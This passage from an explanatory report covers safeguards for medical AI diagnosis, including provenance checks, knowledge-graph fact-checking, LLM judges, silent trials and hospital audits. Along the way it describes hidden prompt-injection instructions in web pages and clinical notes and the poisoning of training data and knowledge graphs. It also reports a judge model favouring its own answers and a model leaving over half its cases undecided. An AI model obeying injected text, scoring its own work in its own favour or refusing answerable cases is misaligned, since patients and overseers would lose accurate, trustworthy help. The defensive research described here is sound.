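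How a clinician should settle a disagreement with the model depends largely on whether the clinician has information that the model was not given. If both have only the same written notes, and the model has proved more accurate on similar patients, a doctor's hunch is a weak reason to override it. A new examination finding, a patient's refusal of surgery or a local outbreak is a much better reason. The model also has to be more accurate in that particular clinic. A model that is right in 95% of published cases may be right much less often when the notes are short or someone has copied a wrong diagnosis into them, and supervision is more valuable when the model is less accurate.

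Giving clinicians the final decision does not ensure that they use it well. Physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial often accepted planted errors they were free to reject, and Penda's clinicians often ignored sound warnings. A clinic therefore needs to measure both o and c among its own staff, as well as the model's accuracy. If c fell from 0.7 to 0.3 as clinicians lost skill or stopped checking, the combined accuracy of the 90% accurate AI and its supervisor would fall from 94.3% to 90.3%. Patients would then have almost no protection from the model's errors, even though a clinician still signed every decision.

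## Technical safeguards for sources, models and outputs

Clinicians miss many of the wrong answers they see, so developers need to stop more of them earlier. Developers can intervene before training, when a system fetches documents, or after the model has written its answer. They can also change how the model behaves when it lacks the information to answer.

### Provenance records and retractions

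A provenance record stays attached to a document and lists its publisher, publication date, version and later history. If a journal retracts a paper, a developer with such records can find every copy in the training corpus and the search index. Citation records can also expose weak support. They would have shown that the Indian study's statement about bixonimania, the invented eye disease, rested on a single preprint, but not that the preprint and the blog posts had the same author, because she published the preprint under an invented name.

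A web address doesn't reliably show who wrote a text. NYU Langone describes how an attacker could hide a fake article in a page's invisible code, where a crawler can still collect it. Its example is a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anesthesia. If someone planted that text on a hospital's website, a record based on the address would list the hospital as its source.

Hidden text can also contain instructions to the model. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a framework for health systems, warns that such instructions in a web page or clinical note can change a model's behavior. It describes this as often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for tools already in use, and recommends checking the provenance of everything a system retrieves.

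Retracted papers are the easiest false text to remove, because public lists such as the Retraction Watch Database identify them. Software can compare each paper's identifier with these lists and drop any match from a search index the same day. It can't remove a paper from a model that has already trained on it, and the model's answers probably won't reflect the retraction.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles, without web access. GPT OSS 120B wrongly described 82% of them as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 72B 88%. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason. The models made only 28 false claims of retraction about 34,070 sound articles, but any system that nearly always answers "not retracted"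 will make few such errors. Thelwall did not test the leading commercial models. It is safer to design any model to look up whether a paper has been retracted.

Checking sources against a retraction list misses papers that journals have not yet retracted, as well as blog posts that repeat retracted findings. The *Cureus* article that cited bixonimania went unretracted for 16 months. Researchers have tried to train models to recognize bad papers from their content, as in *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025), a detector for retracted biomedical articles. Such a detector might flag a paper before the journal acts. But the evidence of fraud is often outside the article, in raw data or in correspondence with fake reviewers, so the text alone will not always reveal it.

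### Filters that judge medical accuracy

Developers' current quality filters mostly score how a page reads. A filter for accuracy would have to extract the medical claims on a page and compare them with reliable references. Computing costs are probably not the main obstacle. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, processing 100 billion tokens of medical text would cost about $100,000, or about $1 million with ten times as much reference material added.

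Judging the quality of evidence is harder for language models than answering clinical questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on questions drawn from systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. GPT-5 answered 67.8% of the questions correctly but classified the quality of the evidence correctly only 38.8% of the time, little better than the weaker GPT-4o-mini's 32.1%. OpenAI has since released several newer models.

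Both models also did better on reviews that other researchers had cited often. A filter that relies on what a model learned in training may therefore do poorly on quack diagnoses, because few researchers write about them. Accuracy improved substantially when the models received relevant text, which is a reason to build the filter around looking claims up.

Developers must also decide how strictly to filter training data. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a tutorial written from a clinical perspective, advises removing any sample with harmful content. This is sensible for the example conversations used in post-training, which are few enough to check.

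The same rule would do much more harm in pretraining. It would remove patients' own accounts first, since many are roughly written and mix accurate descriptions of symptoms with doubtful explanations. At the 1.29% rate of misinformation found in cancer forums, a filter that caught 90% of false posts and wrongly dropped 5% of sound ones would discard about four sound posts for every false one.

A filter that compares pages with accepted references can also remove accurate pages about rare or newly recognized illnesses, because those references contain little about them. In the summer of 2020, such a filter could have removed accurate descriptions of long COVID, which had no official clinical definition until the following year.

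A model also needs to be trained on text about a myth to correct it. A crude filter that dropped every page in Dolma connecting vaccines with autism would remove about 100,000 refutations along with 46,000 false pages. A more precise filter could keep the refutations, but the training data would still contain less of the language that believers use. The model might then fail to recognize that someone who describes feeling "tired but wired" has probably been reading about adrenal fatigue.

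Source labels are a way to keep this text but limit its influence. During training, the developer puts a short marker before each document, such as "patient forum" or "retracted paper", and the model can learn how far to rely on each kind. The experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that this can work, though the effect was small. A single label for a whole site is too coarse when a clinic's site describes high blood pressure correctly but also sells a useless test. And if a journal retracts a paper after training, the model has already learned from the old label.

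### Closed collections

Retrieval from a closed collection of guidelines and journals keeps sellers' pages out of the model's input. The operator can also make corrections quickly, replacing an outdated guideline without retraining the model. Lotan and colleagues found that none of 4,979 OpenEvidence citations was fabricated, which shows that such a system can at least cite real papers.

Evaluations of the answers themselves are mostly favorable, but the evidence is weak. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions. They rated about 88% of the searches completely or almost entirely accurate, and 73% satisfactorily comprehensive. Results from searches in the United States matched management guidelines more closely than results from elsewhere. The raters were the study's own authors, and common conditions are the easiest test for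 a system built on major journals.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. It used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence in June, and 149 physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, the other three with web search. On accuracy, the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost was +24.7 points for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5.

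OpenEvidence also led on 187 questions from OpenAI's HealthBench, though by a smaller margin (14.1 points on accuracy). This suggests its advantage does not come only from the choice of questions.

However, OpenEvidence collected the data and ran the survey, although the researchers are not affiliated with it. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the evaluation, and about half of those already had an OpenEvidence account. The median time for a comparison was just over two minutes, which is enough to form a preference but rarely enough to check a claim against its source. OpenEvidence's biggest lead, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources, but that version of the test hid the citations, so the physicians must have judged source quality from the text of the answers.

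Feng and colleagues also discuss a study with the opposite result, in which general models beat specialized tools, including OpenEvidence. It used 12 graders at one institution and questions from a hospital's or company's own ChatGPT system. In each study, the better-performing tools were the kind that clinicians had originally put the questions to. Neither study shows whether searching a closed collection makes answers more accurate, because the systems also differ in their models, instructions and style. Testing that would require using one model and changing only what it may search. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since June.

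Reproducibility is another weakness. Julia Martyniuk and Cara McNeil (2026), a librarian and a library assistant, reviewed *OpenEvidence* for a Canadian journal and asked it about cervical screening twice, four weeks apart. The first report had 13 references and the second had 23. American sources made up 92% of the first list and 83% of the second, compared with 68% in UpToDate, a reference work written by human experts. A Canadian doctor has to state the country in the question to get locally relevant advice. Unlike OpenEvidence, UpToDate names its authors and their financial interests. It costs $579 a year, while OpenEvidence is free to clinicians because it carries advertising.

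Closed collections still contain weak papers. Wiley, one of OpenEvidence's partners, bought Hindawi in 2021, and Hindawi retracted 8,000 articles in 2023. The partnership may not cover those journals, but a respected publisher's name doesn't guarantee the quality of every article. According to *HealthContradict*, a study of how models handle conflicting sources, developers of biomedical retrieval have focused more on finding relevant documents than on their quality. A system that selected documents only for relevance would have favored the fake preprint on bixonimania when a user asked about that condition.

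An operator can reduce this problem by checking for retractions daily and ranking large trials and current guidelines above small studies. It can also retrieve documents that disagree with each other, since strong models recovered well from a false sentence when a true one appeared beside it, though this helps only if someone has published the correct information.

### Checking an answer against a knowledge graph

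The New York University team that poisoned The Pile also built a way to screen a model's answers. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts stored as links between named things. The check has these steps:

1. Software breaks the answer into claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The sentence "The measles vaccine causes autism" becomes (measles vaccine, causes, autism).
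2. It matches the subject and object to entries in the graph, allowing for synonyms such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction".
3. It looks for the claimed relation between the two entries.
4. It flags any claim that the graph does not support.

In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. NYU Langone says it runs in nearly real time on ordinary computers and works with any language model. A reviewer can also see which claim caused the flag.

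Catching harmful content is only half of the task, because a useful check must also leave sound answers alone. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the check's F1 score as 85.7%. This score combines precision (P), the share of flagged passages that really are harmful, with recall (R), the share of harmful passages that the check flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A recall of 91.9% and an F1 score of 85.7% imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly four in five flags in the test were correct. But precision falls as harmful passages become rarer, and they should be much rarer in ordinary use than in output from models that researchers had poisoned.

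Suppose 20 of every 1,000 answers are harmful and the check passes 80% of sound answers. The assumed 80% would fit the test result if a little under half of the test passages were harmful.

| | Harmful | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 196 | 214 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 784 | 786 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The share of flags that are right is then:

18.4 / (18.4 + 196) ≈ 0.086, or about 9 in 100

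A clinician who saw ten false alarms for every real one would soon start to ignore the alarms. Clinicians at Penda Health ignored many red warnings even though most of them were sound. For half of the flags to be right, the check would have to leave about 98% of sound answers unflagged.

The check could still be useful as a first screen. An answer that passes it has only about a 0.2% chance of being harmful, compared with 2% before. The 214 flagged answers, about a fifth of the original volume, could then go to a slower, more careful check. This second check would need to use different evidence, because if it used the same graph, it would repeat most of the same mistakes.

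### Scoring claims instead of looking them up

Looking up a direct link between two concepts in a knowledge graph can fail because the graph may connect them only indirectly. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents FAITH, a method that follows chains of links. Its graph combines over 200 medical vocabularies and holds 3.4 million concepts with more than 23 million relationships.

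After GPT-4o extracts the claims, FAITH finds the shortest path between each claim's subject and object. It then measures how closely the relations along that path match the relation in the claim, because a drug may be directly linked to a disease either as a treatment or as something that patients with the disease must avoid. FAITH gives less weight to longer paths and to paths through very general concepts. Each claim receives a score from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (well supported), and the answer's score is the average.

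Twenty British clinicians graded answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and an official source. FAITH automatically scores the claims in an answer. Its scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the clinicians' grades, higher than any other automatic method in the comparison. The claim that clinicians marked as the worst in an answer was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims 83.6% of the time. The comparison used only 16 questions, and the developers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 have since released newer versions.

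An average score can hide a dangerous claim. If nine claims in an answer score 0.8 and one scores −0.8, the average is still 0.64. A medical service should therefore act on the lowest score as well as the average.

FAITH also labels any claim whose terms are missing from the graph as unverifiable and excludes it from the score. This could be a serious gap for quack diagnoses, because an invented disease has no entry and FAITH would score only the rest of the answer. A check that flags every unsupported claim would catch the invented disease, but it would also flag a real drug approved too recently to be in the graph.

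Some systems check whether an answer agrees with the documents the model retrieved. This can catch hallucinations, but a false document will support a false answer. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) gives the example of a badly chosen passage that may support the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. In these children, aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness of the brain and liver. *MedRAGChecker* therefore also checks claims against a knowledge graph.

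### False papers inside the graph

A medical knowledge graph is only as reliable as its sources. Software builds many of these graphs by reading research papers and adding a link whenever a paper connects two things. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one fake paper could distort such a graph.

"Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models" describes an attack on a graph built from 3,818,528 real papers and used to rank drugs by their apparent relevance to a disease. The attack program, Scorpius, chose a link that would promote a particular drug and had ChatGPT write an abstract supporting it. A second model then rewrote the abstract to make it more effective. Adding one abstract to the collection moved 71.3% of the targeted drugs from the top 1,000 into the top ten for their disease.

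New and rarely studied drugs were easier to promote, which matches the weakness of language models on obscure subjects. A graph built from preprints was easier to distort than an equally large one built from peer-reviewed papers, and larger graphs with more kinds of entry were harder to distort. Strict screening for suspicious links reduced the effect, but a screen based on GPT-4 missed 78.2% of the fake papers. Newer language models than those in the study would probably write more convincing fake abstracts, and may also be better at detecting them.

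The experiment measured rankings for drug research and did not test fact-checking. But if a chatbot's answers were checked against the same graph, the planted link could let a false claim pass. One fake paper could make both safeguards fail by entering both the closed collection that supplies the answers and the graph used to check them.

Graphs built by experts are harder to poison, but they take longer to include new findings, and their gaps also cause errors. FAITH's performance fell when Zhou and colleagues randomly deleted 20% of the concepts in its graph, and also when they added false links equal to 20% of the total.

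### A second model as the judge

Developers often ask another language model to check an answer, since it can read free text and needs no graph. In the OpenEvidence survey, Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. The models usually agreed with the physicians on the best system but ranked the others differently. Average agreement, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favored its own answers. Combining the three models' judgments gave −0.07, no better than chance.

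These figures are rough because they come from ranking only four systems. They also measure preferences between answers, and a judge that ranks styles badly might still detect a lethal dose. But a model from the same company as the one it checks is a poor choice of judge, since it may make the same factual errors as well as have the same stylistic preferences. A judge does better when it can inspect more than the answer. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment, a monitor caught far more corrupted decisions by reading a model's reasoning than by reading its final response.

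### Confidence and abstention

A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. A developer could have such a model withhold any answer below a set confidence threshold. The rule for deciding when to treat a patient also gives this threshold. If a right answer brings a benefit B and a wrong one does harm H, the model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds H/(H + B). For a question about chest pain, where a wrong answer might do 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold would be 19/20, or 95%.

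Such a rule can't rely on current models' stated confidence, because the chatbots in the psychiatric triage test were highly confident even when they under-triaged emergencies. Retrieval can make the problem worse. When Mo and colleagues gave the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct trial reports with absurd treatments, almost all its probability moved to a single answer, leaving very little on "uncertain". The shift occurred before the model generated any text and was about as large for a poison as for a real medicine.

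A separate check can identify unreliable answers better than a model's own uncertainty can. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o answer medical exam questions and withheld between 5% and 50% of the answers, starting with those that had the lowest FAITH scores. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose more than when they withheld the answers with the highest model uncertainty.

A model that abstains always withholds some right answers. Suppose it answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the 200 answers with the lowest scores contain half of its 150 errors. Withholding those 200 raises accuracy on the rest from 85% to about 91% (725 of 800), but 125 of the withheld answers were right. Losing them may matter a good deal to a patient who has nobody else to ask, though it matters little to one who can call a doctor. Models can also be far too cautious. Claude Opus 4.8 left more than half of Feng,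 Lu and colleagues' stepwise cases undecided.

A model's uncertainty is a better guide to hallucinations than to false claims learned in training. Software can detect many invented citations by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers. A false claim that appeared on thousands of training pages will come back every time, and the model may assign it a high probability because people often write it.

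### Asking questions and challenging premises

Asking for missing information is the best-supported change to a model's behavior. Interviewing users improved accuracy in the Fitbit study by Breda and colleagues, and stopping models from answering too early improved it in the stepwise cases. But the researchers in the stepwise cases knew when the findings were sufficient, and a chatbot would have to determine this itself.

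A false premise is harder to deal with, because models often know the relevant fact and answer anyway. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that tests of medical knowledge don't measure this risk. In their 2025 experiments, reminding the stronger models to recall the facts largely worked. Fine-tuning smaller models on refusals also largely worked, but those models then refused some valid requests.

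Other simple remedies have done worse. Mo and colleagues found that telling models to act as an experienced clinician and reviewer of trials made no difference to how they treated absurd evidence. Using a larger model did not help either, since Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters was about as likely to accept such evidence as small models were. Extra training on medical text also made no improvement in the one specialized model they compared.

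In Sambara and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 often went along with a patient's false assumptions even when it was given a list of them, so an instruction in the prompt may not be enough. A developer could instead split the task, first listing the question's assumptions and then checking each one against retrieved guidelines. The software would pass the original question to the model only if the assumptions held, and would otherwise have the model explain the problem. This adds delay, and the check would not work for assumptions that the guidelines don't cover.

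It could also challenge patients who are right. Someone with ME/CFS who asks how to avoid getting worse after exercise assumes that exercise can worsen the illness, which some older guidelines would contradict. Tests of any such safeguard should therefore include true premises that sound doubtful and measure how often the system rejects them.

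## Testing, supervision and monitoring in the clinic

Every technical safeguard lets some errors through, and a developer's test results may not hold for a particular hospital's patients and notes. A hospital therefore needs to test a diagnostic system itself before the system influences care, and to keep checking it afterward, because both the system and the patients change.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes companies, issued joint guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It describes seven elements a hospital should have in place, including a governance team, local testing, monitoring and staff training, but sets no accuracy threshold for any AI system. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary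 certification for hospitals, based on similar standards, that does not validate individual AI products.

### Testing on local records

Software can become much less accurate when it moves to a new hospital. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan checked a program that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program, which was not a language model, missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Its developer had reported much better results.

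A hospital can start by testing the system on a random sample of its own past visits, with extra emergencies added because the sample would otherwise contain too few. Staff should cut off each record at the point where a clinician would have consulted the system, because later notes often reveal the diagnosis. An order for a lupus test, for example, shows that the doctor suspected lupus. Reviewers can check the system's answers against the discharge diagnosis, but that may be wrong, so they should also check what happened to the patient in the following weeks. Some of the hospital's own doctors should diagnose the same shortened records so that the hospital can compare the system's error rate with theirs.

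Many hospitals use AI without testing it locally. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) cites research in which 61% of hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy locally and 44% had used their own data to check for bias. That research covered predictive models as well as other AI, so the rates for language models may differ.

### Invented conditions and false premises

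Ordinary records rarely contain a quack diagnosis or an invented rule, so a system could do well on them and still accept false claims. Svetat na zdraveto's *ChatGPT вярва на всяка трета медицинска лъжа в социалните мрежи* reports that Omar and colleagues, who planted false recommendations in discharge notes, want such stress tests to be mandatory before hospitals adopt a system and offer their dataset for this. GPT-4o accepted about 10% of the false claims in their study.

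Measured hallucination rates depend heavily on how researchers design the test. The Alberta Medical Association describes one test in which six chatbots had hallucination rates of 50% to 82.7% and often confidently explained conditions that do not exist. Hospitals should therefore compare systems on the same cases and give little weight to any single percentage.

A hospital could build test cases from its own notes. Staff would insert an invented disease into some copies, a false treatment rule written like a hospital protocol into others, and a real but very rare disease into the rest. The rare diseases would help catch systems that reject everything unfamiliar. The hospital should keep the cases private and write new ones from time to time, so that no system can look up the answers.

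### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live records but nobody treating the patients sees its output. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) explains that this lets a hospital measure local performance, check that the software fits its operations and choose thresholds for alerts without affecting care. A silent trial can also expose problems that tests on old records miss. For example, a doctor may not finish a note until the evening, so the system would have only part of it during the visit.

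Researchers have no agreed way to run a silent trial. Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, screened 891 articles published since 2015 and found 75 that described one. Terms and methods varied widely, and no formal guidelines existed. Project CANAIRI, a research collaboration, is now writing some. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting medical AI, according to mivision.

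Reviewers who compare the system's diagnoses with the clinicians' should examine the disagreements and a random sample of the cases where the two agreed. Examining only the disagreements would miss cases in which both made the same mistake, perhaps because both relied on the same outdated guideline.

Silent trials suit software that reads a record, such as the tool at Penda Health. A chatbot that interviews patients cannot be tested this way, because its diagnosis depends on the questions it asks. The closest substitute is probably the setup in Google's AMIE study, where patients chatted with the AI before an appointment while a physician watched.

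### The rule of three

Suppose reviewers find no dangerous error in 300 cases. The true rate could still be about 1%. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no error in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

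p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table applies each limit to a hypothetical hospital that uses the system 50,000 times a year.

| Cases reviewed with no dangerous error | Highest plausible error rate | Dangerous errors a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

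If the reviewers find a single dangerous error in 300 cases, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes that the cases resemble future patients and that reviewers recognize every dangerous error. It also assumes that the cases are independent, which repeated versions of one case are not. The 960 answers in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* came from only 60 vignettes. If none of the answers had been dangerous, the limit would have been closer to 3/60, or 5%, than to 3/960, or 0.3%.

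An overall limit can also hide a much weaker result for the sickest patients. If only 15 of the 300 cases are emergencies, a system could get all 15 right and still miss 18% of emergencies in general. The sample therefore needs extra emergency cases.

### Randomized trials with patient outcomes

None of these tests shows what clinicians will do with the answers or whether patients will be better off. In the Penda trial, the tool improved clinicians' notes but did not clearly reduce treatment failures. Only a trial that randomly assigns patients, clinicians or clinics to groups with or without the system can measure such an effect with much confidence.

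The main difficulty is size. For the usual standard, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average rate of the outcome in the two groups, and d is the difference between them. Suppose a system lowers treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, about the effect the Penda researchers estimated. Then p is 0.0175 and d is 0.005, so each group needs about 11,000 patients. The Penda trial had fewer than 5,000 in each. A trial that randomizes clinicians needs even more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes.

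Few hospitals could run such a trial alone, but a hospital could reasonably rely on a published one if the system, patients and workflow were similar to its own. It could then introduce the system one department at a time, in random order, and compare the departments using it with those still waiting.

Several reporting standards help hospitals judge whether a published trial applies to them.

| Standard | Type of study | What researchers must report about the AI |
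|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | Plans for randomized trials | Version, intended users, and how staff will handle missing or poor input |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Results of randomized trials | Version, how the output contributed to decisions, and any analysis of its errors |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Small early studies in live care | Changes to the system during the study, users' training and safety problems |
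| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Studies of language models in health care | Model, version, prompts and method of evaluation |
| CHART (2025) | Studies of chatbots that give health advice | Model, exact prompts, date of the questions and how reviewers graded the answers |

A badly designed trial can meet all these standards, because they cover only reporting. But many published accounts of chatbot errors omit even the model version, so a hospital can't tell whether the results apply to the product it is buying.

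### Rules for clinicians using the system

Once the system is in use, a hospital can try to reduce automation bias by changing how clinicians work with it. A good change raises the share of the system's wrong answers that clinicians correct (c) without raising the share of its right answers that they overturn (o).

Clinicians who record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's have an independent opinion to compare with it. In a 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Recording a diagnosis first therefore seems to make clinicians reject both wrong advice (c) and correct advice (o) more often, which helps only if the AI is wrong often enough.

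A 2025 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues compared clinicians who saw a language model's opinion before giving their own with clinicians who saw it afterward. The 70 clinicians averaged 85% on diagnostic cases when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when they gave theirs first, and 75% with conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The AI's advice was mostly sound and the researchers had not planted errors in it, so the trial did not test whether either order protects against a bad system.

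**Showing sources.** A clinician who can open the passage behind a claim may notice that it is about children, or that the journal has retracted the paper. The evidence for showing sources is indirect. Explanations of a model's reasoning have had mixed effects, and cues about the likely accuracy of its advice improved physicians' scores in the trial with ChatGPT-5.1. Neither result shows that busy clinicians open citations, or that they reject more wrong answers when they do. Sources are still worth showing because they give a clinician who has doubts something to check.

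**Requiring a second opinion** makes most sense before surgery, chemotherapy or another decision that is hard to reverse. There is good evidence that second opinions change diagnoses in ordinary medicine. In a 2017 Mayo Clinic study of 286 patients referred by primary care providers, the final diagnosis differed distinctly from the original in 21%. The rate would be lower among patients in general, because these patients' doctors had sought help. It is unclear how much a second clinician would add when an AI has advised the first. The second clinician should form an opinion before seeing either the AI's answer or the colleague's, because otherwise both clinicians may accept the same mistake.

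Fogliato and colleagues also found that the radiologists who had committed to a reading were less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with the AI. A hospital that tells clinicians to record their own diagnosis first should therefore require second opinions for the most serious decisions.

### Model updates, audits and switching off

A vendor can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released three months apart. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The task was not medical, and OpenAI has since replaced both versions, but the result shows that an update can make a model worse at something its users depend on.

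Performance can also drift when the model stays the same, for example because a new infection reaches the area or a guideline changes. If clinicians copy the system's suggestions into their notes, it may later process its own suggestions as part of the patient's history. Labeling AI-written text in the record would reduce that risk.

The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to set up channels for vendors to report changes that might require an unplanned check. A hospital could go further and sign a contract that requires advance notice and lets it keep the old version while it tests the new one. It would then run its private cases through both versions and compare individual answers as well as the averages. If the old version is right in 450 of 500 cases and the new one in 455, the new version may have corrected 25 errors and introduced 20, one of which could be a missed heart attack.

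Routine audits are also necessary, because people report only the errors they notice. Suppose dangerous errors rise from 1% of cases to 3%, and doctors review 100 random cases a month. If they investigate whenever they find three or more dangerous errors, they have only a 58% chance of detecting the increase in any given month. While the rate is still 1%, they will have a false alarm in about 8% of months. A larger sample, or a running total over several months, would detect real increases more reliably and cause fewer false alarms.

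The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large AI models in health also recommends that independent auditors assess models after their release on a large scale and publish the results broken down by type of user, for example by age, race or disability. Unlike a hospital's own audit, an outside audit could reveal a fault in a model that many hospitals use.

An audit achieves little if nobody can act on it. The hospital should name someone on every shift who can switch the system off without waiting for a committee. It should also decide in advance what would justify doing so. Staff also need to practice working without the system. ECRI, an American non-profit patient safety organization, ranks being unprepared for a sudden loss of electronic systems second on its 2026 list of health technology hazards.

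### Incident reports and harms that leave no trace

ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* describes chatbots that suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts. One wrongly told ECRI that a return electrode, a pad that carries current away from the body during surgery, could go over the shoulder blade, a placement that could burn the patient. ECRI advises hospitals to set up AI governance committees, train clinicians and audit the tools regularly.

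ECRI's ranking of AI chatbot misuse as the top health technology hazard for 2026 is an informed judgment and does not mean that chatbots injure more people than any other technology. Blum's *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care tops 2026 Health Tech Hazard* reports that ECRI draws on member surveys, published research, its own laboratory tests and incident investigations. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI tested only general chatbots and left out ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence, so the ranking is weak evidence about products built for health care.

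Counting injuries would require incident reports. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, points out that the law already requires harmful incidents involving medicines and medical devices to be reported to government. For AI, the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend voluntary, confidential reports to an independent organization that can look for patterns across hospitals, which they argue avoids a "stifling regulatory burden". Confidentiality may encourage staff to report their own mistakes, but voluntary systems usually receive reports of only a fraction of incidents, so a low count is poor evidence of safety.

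Hospital reports also miss what happens when patients use a chatbot at home. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues argue in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (*Nature Health*, October 2026) that the way the industry works hides such harms. Only the company and the user can see the conversation, and the doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning never learned exactly what ChatGPT had told him. Users often have no sign that an answer was wrong.

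The researchers propose several remedies:

- Users would have a right to retrieve their own health conversations and show them to a clinician.
- A reporting system like the one for drug side effects would collect and investigate harmful exchanges.
- Companies would disclose how their models handle health questions and which conversations they flag internally.
- Independent researchers would have continuing access to the systems in every language they serve.
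- Social media platforms would label AI-generated health content.

Giving users access to their own conversations is probably the easiest of these, since the major chatbots already save them in users' accounts unless they are deleted. Researchers' access may be harder to secure. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that the European Union already requires very large platforms to give researchers access, and that compliance has fallen well short. They also warn that wider access to health conversations creates privacy risks.

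Kaicheng Yang, one of the researchers, does not expect companies to build such a system voluntarily, because it conflicts with their incentive to make money (Independent en Español's *Revelan la aterradora razón por la que pedir consejos de salud*). Digital Trends reports that the paper also urges policymakers to consider malpractice liability for chatbot companies.

24 Chasa's *Учени сигнализират* describes a proposal for platforms to hold back AI-generated health content until competent medical bodies have approved it. This looks impractical, since the paper itself argues that health agencies could not feasibly check the millions of personalized messages AI can produce.

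### Cost and delay

Hospitals object that they can't afford all this testing and monitoring. Palmieri and colleagues note that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that a small one will probably buy a finished product and trust the vendor's assurances. They also question why thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same work. Hospitals rely on state licensing agencies to test new doctors' competence, but no such agency exists for AI.

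CHAI has proposed private assurance laboratories that would test products for everyone. The Biden administration was sympathetic to the idea, but the Trump administration opposes it. Critics fear that CHAI, which has many industry members, could entrench the largest vendors and become an unofficial regulator.

Delay is the more serious objection to randomized trials. The Penda trial enrolled its last patients in July 2025, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since. A hospital that insisted on a trial of the exact version on sale would never adopt anything, and its patients would miss any benefit the system offers. A workable compromise is to require one good trial of the system and its workflow, then test each new version on the private cases and in a short silent trial. This assumes a new version that passes those tests will help patients as much as the one in the trial,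 which is plausible but unproven.

Sharing results would reduce the work of the remaining tests. If a physician needs ten minutes to review a case, 300 cases take 50 hours, which even a small hospital might manage, while 3,000 take 500 hours. Ten hospitals that each reviewed 300 cases of the same version could pool them and, if they found no dangerous error, put the upper limit on the rate of such errors at 0.1% instead of 1%. The lower limit would apply only to hospitals with similar patients and records, so each hospital would still have to check its own 300 cases.

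## Law and responsibility for AI diagnoses

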